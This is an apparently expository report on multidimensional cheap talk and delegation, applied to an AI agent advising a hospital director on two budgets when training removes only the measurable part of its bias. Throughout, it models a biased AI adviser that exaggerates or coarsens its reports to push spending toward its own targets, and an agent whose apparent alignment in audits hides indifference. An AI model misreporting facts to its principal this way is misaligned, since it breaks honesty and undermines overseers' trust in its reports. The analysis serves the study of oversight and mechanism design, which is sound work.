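# Multidimensional cheap talk and delegation when training removes only some of an agent's biases

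## What are cheap talk, delegation and a bias with several dimensions?

Cheap talk and delegation are two ways for someone responsible for a decision to use the knowledge of someone better informed. In cheap talk, the informed party sends a message that nobody can verify and that affects the two parties only through the decision, which the other party is then free to make as it likes. In delegation, the informed party makes the decision itself, within limits the other party set beforehand. Economists have studied both since the late 1970s, mostly with firms, regulators and legislatures in mind. The informed party usually wants something a little different from what the other party wants, which affects both what it says and what it chooses. When there are several decisions, the two may disagree a lot on one and hardly at all on another, so their disagreement has to be described by a list of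 numbers, one for each decision.

The theory applies fairly directly to AI systems. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models, uses the standard cheap-talk model because AI advisers usually speak after they have seen the relevant input and cannot commit in advance to a disclosure policy.

### Two budgets and one agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to plan two yearly budgets, one for medicines and one for preventive care. The agent has read the hospital's records and correspondence and knows how large each budget should be, but the hospital's director does not. The director is the *principal*, who receives advice or delegates, and whose goals are the standard of success. The AI is the *agent*, or the adviser when it only gives advice. The *state* consists of the two correct amounts, θ1 for medicines and θ2 for prevention, each on a scale from 0 (the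 lowest amount anyone thinks possible) to 1 (the highest).

A year later, the pharmacy's records show how much medicine the patients needed, so an auditor can check the agent's figure. The amount of medicine is therefore a *measured* decision, which the principal can score and use for training. Prevention spending is an *unmeasured* decision, because no record shows how many illnesses a larger budget would have averted.

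The director would like each budget to equal the corresponding fact, and the loss from a miss is the square of its size. Under this quadratic loss, a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1, and a director who is unsure of a fact does best to choose its expected value. The agent's loss has the same form, but its targets are θ1 + b1 for medicines and θ2 + b2 for prevention. The pair (b1, b2) is the *bias vector*. A positive entry means that the agent would spend more than the director would, perhaps because people who rated its plans in an earlier round of training liked generous ones. Saying that the agent "wants" the higher figure is shorthand for saying that its behaviour tends towards that outcome. The basic theory assumes that both sides know the biases but only the agent knows the state.

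This report measures outcomes by their *error*, the expected squared distance between the decision taken and the principal's ideal, either for one decision or summed over all of them.

### What an adviser can say about one decision

Suppose there is a single budget with a positive bias b, and the state is uniform on [0,1], so every amount is equally likely. A director with no information sets the budget at 1/2. The error is the variance of the state, 1/12, or about 0.083.

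Could the agent simply report the figure? If the director took reports at face value, the agent would add b to each of them. A director who saw this coming would subtract b, the agent would then add 2b, and so on without end. An exact language cannot survive this, though a coarse one can. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. (An equilibrium is a pair of habits, one for sending messages and one for responding to them, such that neither side gains by changing its own.)

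Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015), in *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria*, give a short proof that messages must be coarse. Suppose the agent's messages can lead the director to either of two decisions, u or the higher v. The agent is indifferent between them at some state m, where its ideal decision, m + b, is halfway between u and v, so m = (u + v)/2 − b. It prefers u in states below m and v in states above m. The director sets each decision at the average of the states that lead to it, so u must be below m, which requires v − u to exceed 2b. Since all decisions must be more than 2b apart, not many fit on a range of length 1, and each message has to cover a whole stretch of neighbouring states. The argument does not require the state to be uniformly distributed.

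This depends on the agent being able to exaggerate by a small amount. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, points out that a small enough bias does no harm when there are finitely many possible states. If budgets came only in steps of a quarter, an agent with a bias below 1/8 would rather tell the truth than exaggerate by a full step.

When the state is uniformly distributed, the interval lengths can be calculated exactly. Each decision is the midpoint of its interval, and at each boundary the agent must be indifferent between the decisions on either side. Wolitzky's version of this condition implies that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The agent is always tempted to overstate the state, so a low report is more believable than a high one, and messages about low states can be more precise.

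The rest is arithmetic. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, and together they must fill the range from 0 to 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Two intervals therefore require a bias b below 1/4. When the bias is 1/4 or more, the only interval is the whole range, so the adviser conveys nothing.

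The same lengths give the error. A director who knows only that the state lies in an interval of length L still faces a variance of L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. Adding up L³/12 over all the intervals gives

error = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss that would remain if the N intervals were equal. The second is the extra loss that arises because they are unequal, and it grows with the bias.

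Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work through the case b = 0.1 in *Noisy talk*. Three intervals would require 12b to be below 1, but it is 1.2, so there are two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The director sets the budget at 0.15 after the low message and at 0.65 after the high one. At the boundary the agent's ideal is 0.4, halfway between the two budgets, as equilibrium requires. The error is 37/1200, or 0.031, against 0.083 with no information.

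This is the best of several equilibria. There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the director ignores them. The agent has no reason to send informative messages to a director who ignores them, and the director has no reason to act on messages that carry no information. There is some reason to expect a more informative equilibrium. As Wolitzky notes, the agent's expected loss in equilibrium equals the director's plus b², so the agent also does worse when its messages are less informative, and before the agent learns the facts both would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals. The error is usually quoted at the largest N that the bias permits, although the two parties need not reach that equilibrium.

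More elaborate forms of communication reduce the error only slightly at this level of bias. Blume and colleagues found that occasional transmission errors can help, because they soften the principal's response to a message and so weaken the agent's reason to distort it. If one message in 126 goes wrong, the error at b = 0.1 falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that a mediator cannot bring the error below b(1 − b)/3 if the principal is free to ignore its recommendations. At b = 0.1 this limit is exactly 0.030, which the noisy messages already reach. Noise matters more for biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where it allows some communication and plain talk conveys nothing.

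### What a limit on discretion can do

To get well below 0.03, the director has to give up the freedom to react to what the agent reveals. Economists call this the delegation problem, and it goes back to Bengt Holmström's work, including *On The Theory of Delegation*. The principal commits to a *delegation set*, a set of decisions from which the agent may choose, and then accepts whatever the agent picks. For an AI system, the delegation set could be defined by something as simple as a spending limit in the software.

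In the simplest case, the director sets no limit and the agent chooses a budget of θ + b. The agent knows θ exactly, so the budget is always off by the same known amount, b, and the error is b². At b = 0.1 that is 0.010, a third of the error under cheap talk, where the director has only a vague report of θ to act on.

Delegation works only if the director keeps the promise to accept the agent's choice. If the agent sets the budget at 0.6, the director can work out that the right figure was 0.5 and will be tempted to cut the budget to that. An agent that expects the cut will ask for 0.7. The agent's choice is then only a message, and the two are back to cheap talk, with its error of 0.031.

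A limit improves on full discretion, and since the agent errs upwards, the limit should be a cap. A cap at c binds whenever the agent's ideal exceeds c, which happens for all states between c − b and 1. The decision is c in all of those states, so the director wants c to equal their average, (c − b + 1)/2. Solving for c gives 1 − b. At b = 0.1, the agent may spend anything up to 0.9, and the cap binds when the right amount is above 0.8.

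Other restrictions only make the director worse off. Suppose the director also forbade a range of decisions of width g in the middle. An agent whose ideal decision fell inside the gap would move to the nearer edge, about as often up as down. Average overspending would stay at b, but these moves would add g²/12 to the error for those states. A binding floor would be even worse, because it would make an agent that already spends too much spend more.

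Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, established that the cap at 1 − b is the best deterministic rule, and Goltsman and colleagues later proved that rules with an element of chance cannot beat it. The error follows from the rule. For states up to 1 − 2b the agent has its way and the director misses by b, which contributes b²(1 − 2b). For the states above that the budget stays at 1 − b, and the miss runs from b too much down to b too little, which contributes 2b³/3. Altogether:

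error = b² − 4b³/3, for b up to 1/2.

At b = 0.1 this is 0.0087. At b = 1/2 it equals 1/12, the error with no information, because the agent would spend its whole allowance in every state. The director may as well fix the budget at 1/2, and this remains the best rule for larger biases.

*Truthful AI Advisors* lists the same interval counts as this table for biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The formulas above give the errors.

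| Bias b | Intervals in talk | Error with talk | Error with full discretion | Error with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 | 0.0057 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
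| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Even unlimited discretion beats talk whenever talk conveys any information, because the second term in the formula for talk is at least b², the loss from unlimited discretion, when there are two or more intervals. Unlimited discretion becomes worse than deciding blind only when b exceeds about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found the same pattern more generally: a principal prefers handing over control to asking for advice, as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

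When the bias is small, a cap improves only slightly on full discretion, and at b = 0.1 most of the benefit of delegation comes from letting the agent decide at all. Koessler and Martimort (2008), in *Multidimensional communication mechanisms*, describe this as a choice between rules and discretion. A rigid rule keeps both the agent's preferences and its knowledge out of the decision, while discretion lets both influence it. In their model the agent's ideal lies below the principal's, so the cap becomes a floor, but the logic is otherwise the same. The assumption that the state is uniformly distributed affects the exact numbers more than the shape of the rule. According to Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, a single interval of permitted decisions remains optimal under a constant bias for every log-concave distribution (a broad family that includes the bell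 curve).

### A bias vector, and training that removes part of it

With the second budget included again, the director's loss is (y1 − θ1)² + (y2 − θ2)², where y1 and y2 are the budgets actually set, and the agent's loss is (y1 − θ1 − b1)² + (y2 − θ2 − b2)². Both parties give the two budgets equal weight.

Because the auditor can check medicines, the hospital or the agent's developer can score the agent's medicine figures against the pharmacy's records and train the agent until the systematic gap is gone. No comparable check exists for prevention. *Partial debiasing* is training that sets some entries of the bias vector to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Here it turns (b1, b2) into (0, b2). This is an idealisation, since training on one kind of behaviour may well affect another, but it isolates the effect of removing one disagreement while another remains.

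A zero in the bias vector means that the agent *shares the principal's goal* on that decision. If the medicines budget misses the right figure, the agent loses exactly as much as the director does. An agent with *no stake* in the decision, by contrast, has no term for medicines in its loss, so its loss is the same whether the budget is right, far too high or zero. The two can look identical in an audit, because an agent with no stake has no reason to misreport and may happen to report accurately.

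A slight bias makes the advice of an agent with no stake much less informative than that of an agent that shares the director's goal. Suppose training leaves behind a faint preference for larger medicine budgets, worth 0.02 to the agent per unit of spending. For an agent that shares the director's goal, this moves the ideal from θ1 to θ1 + 0.01. Its advice on medicines can still distinguish seven intervals, and the error is 0.003. For an agent with no stake, this is its only preference about medicines, so it wants the highest budget in every state. The director learns nothing from its messages about medicines alone, and the error is 0.083. Wolitzky raises a related worry about equilibria in which the adviser is indifferent between its messages. If the adviser also has small stray preferences, it seems that these, rather than the facts, should determine what it says.

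The distinction also affects what the principal can do with an aligned decision. An agent that cares about medicines dislikes risk in the medicines budget. Kleiner shows that a principal who cares little about such a decision can use that risk to influence the agent's behaviour on decisions where the two disagree. The principal can't influence an agent with no stake in medicines this way. Partial debiasing, as defined here, produces an agent that still cares about the aligned decision.

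In the running example, the two states are independent, so knowing the right medicines budget doesn't help predict the right prevention budget. Each state is uniform on [0,1], and the two decisions carry equal weight. Training changes the bias vector from (b, b) to (0, b). Kleiner uses the same setting with equal biases, but sets the agent's ideal equal to the state and the principal's below it, which only relabels the disagreement. If the principal has no information about either budget, the error summed over both is 1/6.

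The director can handle the two budgets separately or together. If the director handled them separately, the one-decision results would apply to each, and partial debiasing could only help. With b1 removed, the adviser could report θ1 exactly, so the error on medicines would fall to zero and the error on prevention would not change. If the director handles them together, an adviser that is biased on both budgets may still be believable about some combination of them, called a *direction of agreement*. A principal who delegates can also use *linking*, which means making what the agent may do on one decision depend on what it does on the other. Both possibilities depend on the whole bias vector, so training that removes b1 also changes what the director can learn and control about prevention, even though b2 is unchanged.

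## Which part of its information can a biased adviser credibly reveal?

Suppose the hospital's adviser wants to overspend by 0.2 on both budgets, so that b = (0.2, 0.2). For now, suppose also that the director fixes total spending at 1, its expected level, and decides only how to divide it. If the right budgets are 0.7 for medicines and 0.4 for prevention, the adviser's ideal is 0.9 and 0.6, which exceeds the total. The closest it can get is 0.65 and 0.35. The difference is 0.3, the same as between the right budgets, so a director who knew the facts would divide the money in the same way. The adviser wants the same extra amount on both budgets, so its bias does not affect the difference it wants between them.

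A similar cancellation works for every bias vector. Let the director choose among decisions on a straight line, y = p + td, where p is a fixed point, d is a direction and t measures how far along the line the decision lies. Write b·v for b1v1 + b2v2, and |v|² for v1² + v2². The adviser's loss is

|y − θ − b|² = |y − θ|² − 2b·(y − θ) + |b|².

If d is at right angles to b, so that b·d = 0, moving along the line leaves b·y unchanged. The last two terms are then constant, and only |y − θ|², the director's own loss, varies. The adviser's favourite decision on the line is therefore the one that follows from telling the truth, however large the bias is, and d is the direction of agreement. For b = (0.2, 0.2), d is (1, −1), the difference between the budgets. For b = (0.4, 0.2), d is (1, −2), so the adviser has no reason to mislead about changes that take 2 from prevention for every 1 they add to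 medicines. If the adviser gives its squared misses unequal weights, α1 and α2, the condition becomes α1b1d1 + α2b2d2 = 0.

In cheap talk, however, the director is free to choose budgets off the line. After hearing a message, the director sets each budget at its expected value, and the budgets stay on the line only if the message gives no information about b·θ, the combination on which the two parties disagree. One way to meet this condition is for the director to learn b·θ from someone else.

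### Two advisers with different biases

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that a principal can generally learn everything from two advisers, however large their biases. With quadratic losses, the two biases only have to be linearly independent, meaning that they do not lie along the same line.

Call the advisers A and B, their biases bA and bB, and their directions of agreement dA and dB. Because the biases are linearly independent, so are the directions, and there is exactly one way to write the state as θ = s·dA + t·dB. Adviser A reports s, adviser B reports t, and the director puts the two together. If B is honest and A reports s′ instead of s, the decision misses the state by (s′ − s)dA. Since dA is at right angles to bA, A's loss is

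(s′ − s)²|dA|² + |bA|²,

which is smallest when s′ = s. The same holds for B. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium and the error is zero.

In the simplest case, one adviser is biased only on medicines and the other only on prevention, and the director asks each about the budget on which it has no bias. In a less obvious case, A's bias is (0.2, 0) and B's is (0.2, 0.2). Under the construction, A reports the correct total and B reports the correct medicines budget, even though B would like to overspend on medicines. B's figure is believable because A's report fixes the total, so every unit B adds to medicines comes out of prevention, where B also wants to spend more.

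An earlier version of the paper, Battaglini (1999), *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves the result and checks how fragile it is. The result holds even when the biases are arbitrarily close to parallel. Every pair of reports fits some possible state, so the director never has to interpret a contradiction. The equilibrium still holds if there is a small chance that an adviser has misread the facts. With quadratic losses, the advisers cannot both do better by agreeing on a lie.

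If the biases are parallel, the two directions of agreement coincide and cover only one of the state's two dimensions. Two copies of one AI model would presumably have parallel biases. The director could still compare their reports and, if both copies are biased upwards, believe the lower report, so that neither gains by exaggerating alone. Battaglini examined this arrangement for a single decision and found it weak, because the advisers can exaggerate together at no risk to either and a small probability of honest mistakes destroys the equilibrium.

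The theorem assumes that both advisers know the state exactly and report simultaneously, or at least privately. (Reports in sequence can also work, but only under a further condition on the advisers' preferences.) It also assumes an unrestricted state space, meaning that any pair of numbers, however large or negative, could be the right pair of budgets.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, dropped this last assumption. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed sum among education, the military and healthcare. One analyst is biased towards education and the other towards the military, so the policymaker takes the military figure from the first and the education figure from the second. If spending cannot be negative, the two figures may add up to more than the whole sum. The policymaker then knows that at least one analyst has lied,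 but not which. Whether an analyst can gain by lying depends on how the policymaker responds to such a contradiction.

Suppose A reports the state θ and B reports θ′. If B is honest, the state is θ′, and A must not prefer the principal's decision to θ′, the decision that matches the state. If A is honest, the state is θ, and B must not prefer the principal's decision to θ. The decisions that A prefers to θ′ when the state is θ′ fill a disc centred on A's ideal, θ′ + bA, with θ′ on its edge. The decisions that B prefers to θ when the state is θ fill a disc centred on θ + bB, with θ on its edge. Ambrus and Takahashi showed that full revelation is possible unless, for some pair of reports, these two discs together cover every decision that the principal could reasonably take.

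Small biases therefore don't prevent full revelation, which is always possible if the lengths of the two bias vectors add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two states. For the two hospital budgets, whose states fill a unit square, half that distance is about 0.71. With larger biases, whether full revelation is possible depends on the directions of the biases and the shape of the state space. On the square, it is possible for biases of any size if the advisers are not biased in opposite directions on either budget. It is impossible if they are biased in opposite directions on one of the budgets and one adviser's bias exceeds 1/2 on both budgets.

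Some of these equilibria require the director to hold odd beliefs. When both advisers lean upwards on both budgets, the director can deter lies by setting both budgets at zero whenever the reports differ at all. A director who heard 0.50 from one adviser and 0.51 from the other would then have to believe that the right amount was zero. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore considered equilibria in which small discrepancies between the advisers' observations have only small effects on the decision. If the state space is a bounded two-dimensional region with a smooth edge, such as a disc, then even with very small biases no equilibrium of this kind is fully revealing unless the biases point in exactly the same direction.

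### How people behave with two advisers

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the two-adviser idea with 492 student subjects at National Taiwan University, in 32 sessions of 50 rounds. The state had two parts, left or right and up or down, and the four combinations were equally likely. One or two senders saw the state and recommended an action, and a receiver who had not seen it chose among four actions. The receiver's best action was never a sender's favourite. In the two-sender games, though, the payoffs made it possible for the receiver to learn the state, with one sender being honest about left or right and the other about up or down.

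The table gives the share of the last 30 rounds in which the receiver took the best action. Random guessing would give 25%. The predictions assume the most informative equilibrium. With one sender, the receiver must still guess among some of the states in that equilibrium, and guessing as well as possible gives the best action half the time overall.

| Game | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One sender, basic payoffs | 39% | 50% |
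| One sender, aligned payoffs | 45% | 50% |
| Two senders, basic payoffs | 48% | 100% |
| Two senders, aligned payoffs | 73% | 100% |
| Two senders, basic payoffs, each speaks on one dimension only | 84% | 100% |

Adding a second sender helped, but only slightly with the basic payoffs. In those games, each sender had one state in which honesty was best only if the other sender was honest with a probability of at least 9/13. In that state senders often recommended their own favourite action instead, and receivers did not reliably ignore the part of a recommendation they should have ignored. With the aligned payoffs, each sender's best choice was to be honest on its own dimension, whatever the other did, and the success rate rose to 73%. Restricting each sender to its own dimension worked even better.

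Lai and colleagues also tested two variants. In the first, they relabelled the states so that one sender had to reveal which diagonal the state lay on, a less natural question than left or right. This made almost no difference. Receivers succeeded in 46% of rounds when senders could recommend any action, and in 84% when each could speak only on its own dimension. In the second, they removed one of the four states, so that one pair of recommendations became contradictory. Full revelation then required receivers to answer the contradiction with a particular action at least four times in five, which they did not do. When a round counted as a success only if the messages had also matched the state, the success rate was 50%, against 84% with all four states. This supports the suspicion that equilibria that depend on odd beliefs are unlikely to occur in practice.

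The experiment tested a simplified version of the theory, since the payoffs fixed in advance which dimension each sender should reveal, whereas in Battaglini's model this depends on the advisers' biases. Lai and colleagues also describe a separate experiment by Vespa and Wilson with a larger, circular state space, in which senders usually revealed only part of their information and tended to exaggerate.

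### Why one adviser is harder

With a single adviser, the director has to infer everything from one message. Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, pointed out that what an adviser reveals about one dimension often reveals something about others, which limits what the adviser can communicate.

With the earlier bias of (0.4, 0.2), the adviser would report θ1 − 2θ2, the combination at right angles to the bias. The adviser wants a high value of 2y1 + y2, because its bias on medicines is twice as large as its other bias. If it reports 1, the highest possible value, the state must be (1, 0), and the director's decision has 2y1 + y2 = 2. If it reports −2, the lowest possible value, the state must be (0, 1), and 2y1 + y2 = 1. The report therefore also moves the decision in the direction of conflict, so the adviser has a reason to prefer some reports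 to others whatever the facts are.

How much this matters depends on the size of the bias. In the formula for the adviser's loss, the term −2b·y grows in proportion to the bias, while |y − θ|² cannot exceed 2 on the unit square. If two messages led to decisions with different values of b·y, an adviser with a large enough bias would send the message with the higher value in every state, and the other would go unused. So when the bias is large, all the decisions that occur in equilibrium must have nearly the same b·y.

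Levy and Razin's earlier working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves this for bounded state spaces. As the bias grows, an informative equilibrium has to satisfy two requirements. First, the decisions must all lie on one line that runs through the average state in the direction of agreement. Second, the adviser must be indifferent at the boundary between two messages, so the boundary must lie halfway between the two decisions. The second requirement depends only on how the state is distributed along the direction of agreement, but the first also depends on how the average state in the direction of conflict changes from one message to the next. A small change in the distribution can therefore break the first requirement without affecting the second, so both hold together only by coincidence. Except in such cases, no message conveys any information once the conflict is large enough.

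Their main example uses the uniform square of the hospital's two budgets. If the biases are equal and the adviser gives both budgets equal weight, it can report the difference θ1 − θ2 exactly, however large the bias. If the weights are unequal, no informative equilibrium remains at large biases. Suppose the adviser gives medicines a weight of 0.6 and prevention 0.4, with a bias of b on each. A director who hears only about the difference would still keep the total at 1. But because the adviser gives medicines more weight, its bias now favours moving spending from prevention to medicines. Minimising its loss with the total fixed at 1 shows that the bias raises its preferred medicines budget by 0.2b. This increase is only 0.04 when b = 0.2, but it is 1 when b = 5, so the adviser then asks for the entire total to go to medicines in every state.

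In a *Supplement* to the 2007 article, Levy and Razin extended the argument to unbounded states and to losses that need not be quadratic. Suppose the average state in the direction of conflict crosses its overall mean k times as the adviser's report varies. When the conflict is large enough, at most k decisions account for nearly all outcomes, so with a single crossing the adviser conveys almost nothing.

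These results concern large conflicts. When conflicts are moderate, talk about both budgets together can be informative even if talk about either one separately cannot. Levy and Razin discuss biases of 0.4 and 0.3 on the uniform square. Both exceed 1/4, so talk about a single budget is uninformative, yet an equilibrium with two messages about the pair exists. In one such equilibrium, the adviser states only whether prevention should get at least 0.255 more than medicines. If so, the director sets medicines at 0.25 and prevention at 0.75, and otherwise at 0.60 and 0.40. The total is 1 in both cases, so the adviser can influence only the difference, on which its bias is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The error summed over both budgets falls from 0.167 to 0.118. If both biases were five times as large, the bias on the difference would be 0.5 and this equilibrium would not exist.

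### When a single adviser can still be believed

Levy and Razin's result does not apply when the report gives no usable information about the direction of conflict, which can happen because of symmetry. With two independent uniform budgets and equal biases, learning the difference D leaves the expected total at 1, whatever D is, because totals equally far above and below 1 are equally likely. The director sets the budgets at (1 + D)/2 and (1 − D)/2. The remaining error is half the variance of the total, or 1/12, compared with 1/6 without information.

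The equilibrium in which the adviser reports the difference between the two budgets exists at every size of bias, but it isn't always the best available. At b = 0.1, reporting an interval for each budget separately gives a total error of 0.062, against 0.083 for reporting the difference. Reporting the difference does better once b exceeds about 0.14. If the state is distributed uniformly over a disc, the distribution is symmetric in every direction, so the adviser can give an informative report whichever way the bias vector points, provided the adviser weights the two decisions equally.

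Independent normal states allow a more general calculation. Let their variances be σ1² and σ2², and let the adviser report m = b2θ1 − b1θ2, the combination at right angles to b. With unequal weights, the adviser would like α1b1y1 + α2b2y2 to be high. The covariance between m and the corresponding combination of the facts is

b1b2(α1σ1² − α2σ2²).

If the covariance between m and b·θ is zero, the director's response to m moves only along the direction of agreement, and the adviser can report m exactly for a bias of any size. Because m and b·θ are jointly normal, zero covariance also makes them independent, so m reveals nothing about b·θ. The covariance is zero for every bias vector when the weights are equal and the variances are equal. If the variances differ, this holds only when the adviser's weights offset the difference.

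The expression is also zero whenever b1 or b2 is zero, whatever the weights and variances. If the adviser is biased on only one decision, the direction of agreement is the other decision. As long as the two facts are independent, telling the truth about one reveals nothing about the other. Sarıtaş and colleagues use the uniform square with a bias of (0.3, 0). Their adviser reports θ2 exactly and nothing about θ1, and the principal's decision is (0.5, θ2). The error is zero on the unbiased coordinate and 1/12 on the biased one. Partial debiasing leaves this kind of bias vector, with the budgets exchanged.

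The result extends to any number of decisions. Sarıtaş and colleagues show that if the state is uniform on a cube of any dimension and the bias affects a single coordinate, the adviser can fully reveal all the others. If that bias exceeds 1/4, the adviser conveys nothing about the biased coordinate, as in the one-decision model. The facts must be independent. If a high value of θ2 made a high value of θ1 more likely, an honest report on θ2 would also move the director's decision on θ1, and the adviser would have a reason to distort the report.

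### When the parties share an ideal but not their priorities

An adviser with no bias may still be unable to report certain facts credibly. In *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2026) study a sender and a receiver who agree on the ideal decision in every state but attach different weights to different errors. The sender would tell the truth if it could convey everything. The difficulty arises because the receiver has limited attention and can respond on fewer issues than the decision has dimensions. An issue may be a single dimension of the decision or a combination of dimensions, such as a total or a difference.

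In their example, a firm's owner sets the budgets of two products. The manager knows the ideal amounts, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but the owner can take in only one number. The owner's loss is 98 times the squared error on the first product plus 2 times the squared error on the second. The manager's loss is 2 times the squared error in the total plus the squared error in the difference. Both budgets are measured from their expected levels, so the owner leaves a budget at 0 after hearing nothing about it.

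The owner would most like to hear about the first product. But suppose the owner used the manager's figure as the first product's budget and left the second at 0. The manager's loss is 3e1² + 3e2² + 2e1e2, where e1 and e2 are the errors on the two products. With e2 fixed at −θ2, the manager minimizes this loss by choosing e1 = θ2/3. The reported figure is therefore too high whenever the second product needs more money, because the manager uses the first budget to make up part of the shortfall in the total. An owner who expected this would not accept the figure as reported.

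The manager can credibly report either the ideal total, which the owner then splits evenly, or the ideal difference. Lipnowski and Ravid show that, in general, the issues a sender communicates must be statistically uncorrelated with the issues it omits. The two groups must also be separable in the sender's loss, so that an error on an issue in one group does not change how much the sender would gain by adjusting an issue in the other. Every division of the decision that meets both conditions supports an equilibrium, and every equilibrium is equivalent to one of this form. The receiver's priorities do not affect which issues the sender can communicate.

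Correlation between the ideal decisions changes which reports are credible. In another of their examples, a school board cares mostly about the curriculum, while its adviser, the head of the teachers' union, cares almost entirely about staffing. The ideal curriculum, ω1, and the ideal staffing level, ω2, are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. The union head cannot credibly report ω1, because the board would adjust staffing in response. The head can report ω1 − ρω2, which gives the board no information about ω2. If the board's weights are again 98 on the curriculum and 2 on staffing, and ρ = 0.5, this report reduces the board's loss by 73.5 out of a possible 100. A report on staffing would reduce it by 26.5.

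These results depend on the assumption that the receiver responds linearly and always uses all of the limited attention available, which rules out babbling. Without that assumption, the same equilibria exist in an ordinary cheap-talk game if the states follow a normal or other elliptical distribution.

A biased adviser can be a safer choice than one who shares the principal's priorities. In the example of the two products, the owner gains 50 out of 100 whether the manager reports the total or the difference, because each contains equal amounts of information about both products. A manager who shared the owner's weights could report on either product separately, and the owner would gain 98 from a report on the first product but only 2 from a report on the second.

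## What can an adviser reveal if it wants the same outcome whatever the facts?

A salesperson on commission wants customers to think highly of every product, good or bad. Economists call such preferences *state-independent*, because the facts don't affect which decisions the adviser prefers. An adviser with a very large bias behaves in almost the same way. On a single decision, an adviser who always wants a higher figure conveys nothing, like the earlier agent whose only preference about medicines was for a larger budget.

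With two products, A and B, the salesperson can compare them. Suppose their qualities, θA and θB, are independent and uniform on [0,1]. The customer rates each product at its expected quality, so both ratings, yA and yB, start at 1/2. The customer ignores a claim that both products are excellent, because the salesperson would make it whatever their qualities. The claim that A is better than B raises A's rating to 2/3, the expected value of the higher of the two qualities, and lowers B's to 1/3. Claiming that B is better does the reverse. The ratings add up to 1 either way, so a salesperson who cares equally about both gains nothing by exaggerating the merits of one product.

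Now suppose A's rating is worth four times as much to the salesperson as B's, so the salesperson wants to maximize 4yA + yB. Under the simple ranking, praise for A is worth 3 and praise for B is worth 2, so the salesperson would always praise A and the customer would learn nothing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, proved that some other comparison is still credible, however unequally the salesperson values the two ratings.

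### The rotating line

The two qualities can be plotted as a point in a square, with θA on the horizontal axis and θB on the vertical. The salesperson says only which side of a straight line through the centre the point is on. If the line is the diagonal θA = θB, this is the simple ranking. The ratings, with A's first, are then (1/3, 2/3) for points above the line and (2/3, 1/3) for points below it, and the salesperson prefers the message "below".

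If the line then rotates half a turn about the centre, it ends up where it started, but its two sides have changed places. The side that began with ratings of (1/3, 2/3) now has ratings of (2/3, 1/3), and the salesperson prefers it. The ratings change smoothly as the line turns, so at some angle in between, the salesperson must like the two messages equally and have no reason to lie.

In equilibrium, the salesperson who values A's rating four times as much as B's says whether θB exceeds 0.32 + 0.36θA. Praise for A moves the customer's ratings of (A, B) from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.56, 0.26), and praise for B moves them to (0.44, 0.74). Both outcomes are worth 2.5 to the salesperson. The customer heavily discounts praise for the product the salesperson favours, but learns a good deal about the other product. The error summed over both products falls from 0.167 without information to 0.106, slightly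 below the 0.111 achieved by the simple ranking when the salesperson favours neither product.

The theorem holds for two or more issues, any continuous preferences over the ratings, including those of an adviser who wants one rating high and another low, and any distribution that gives every part of the range some probability. A political campaign, for example, can be believed when it praises its own candidate, provided the same message also improves the rival's rating. In slides on the paper, Chakraborty and Harbaugh compare the argument to the one showing that any circle around the Earth has a pair of opposite points that are equally warm, because the temperature difference between opposite points changes sign as one moves halfway round.

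In practice, the customer has to know what the salesperson wants, since that determines where the line should go. Uncertainty about it can make the advice less informative. Honesty also depends on the salesperson neither gaining nor losing by telling the truth, which raises Wolitzky's worry that stray preferences would determine what an indifferent adviser says.

The salesperson can also give more detail by dividing the region in which they praise B with a second line, rotated until the two new messages are equally attractive to them. The ratings these messages produce average to the region's old ratings. When the salesperson's preferences are linear, as with 4yA + yB, two equally attractive outcomes are exactly as attractive as their average, so both new messages are worth 2.5, like the old one. Dividing the other region in the same way gives four messages that are all worth the same, and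 the process can continue indefinitely.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh extended this construction to N issues and showed that an adviser with linear preferences can reveal almost all information on N − 1 dimensions, whatever weights it gives the issues. The remaining dimension is the weighted sum that the adviser wants to raise. In the example, that sum is 4θA + θB, and the customer's estimate of it stays at 2.5 after every message.

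### When the adviser gains from talking

Before any message, the customer's ratings are an average of the ratings that the possible messages would produce. In equilibrium the adviser likes all of those equally, so its gain or loss from talking is the same whatever the facts. An adviser with linear preferences neither gains nor loses. If the adviser's preferences are strictly quasiconvex, meaning that it likes a mixture of two equally good outcomes less than either one, every message leaves it better off than silence. If it likes the mixture more than either one, every message leaves it worse off.

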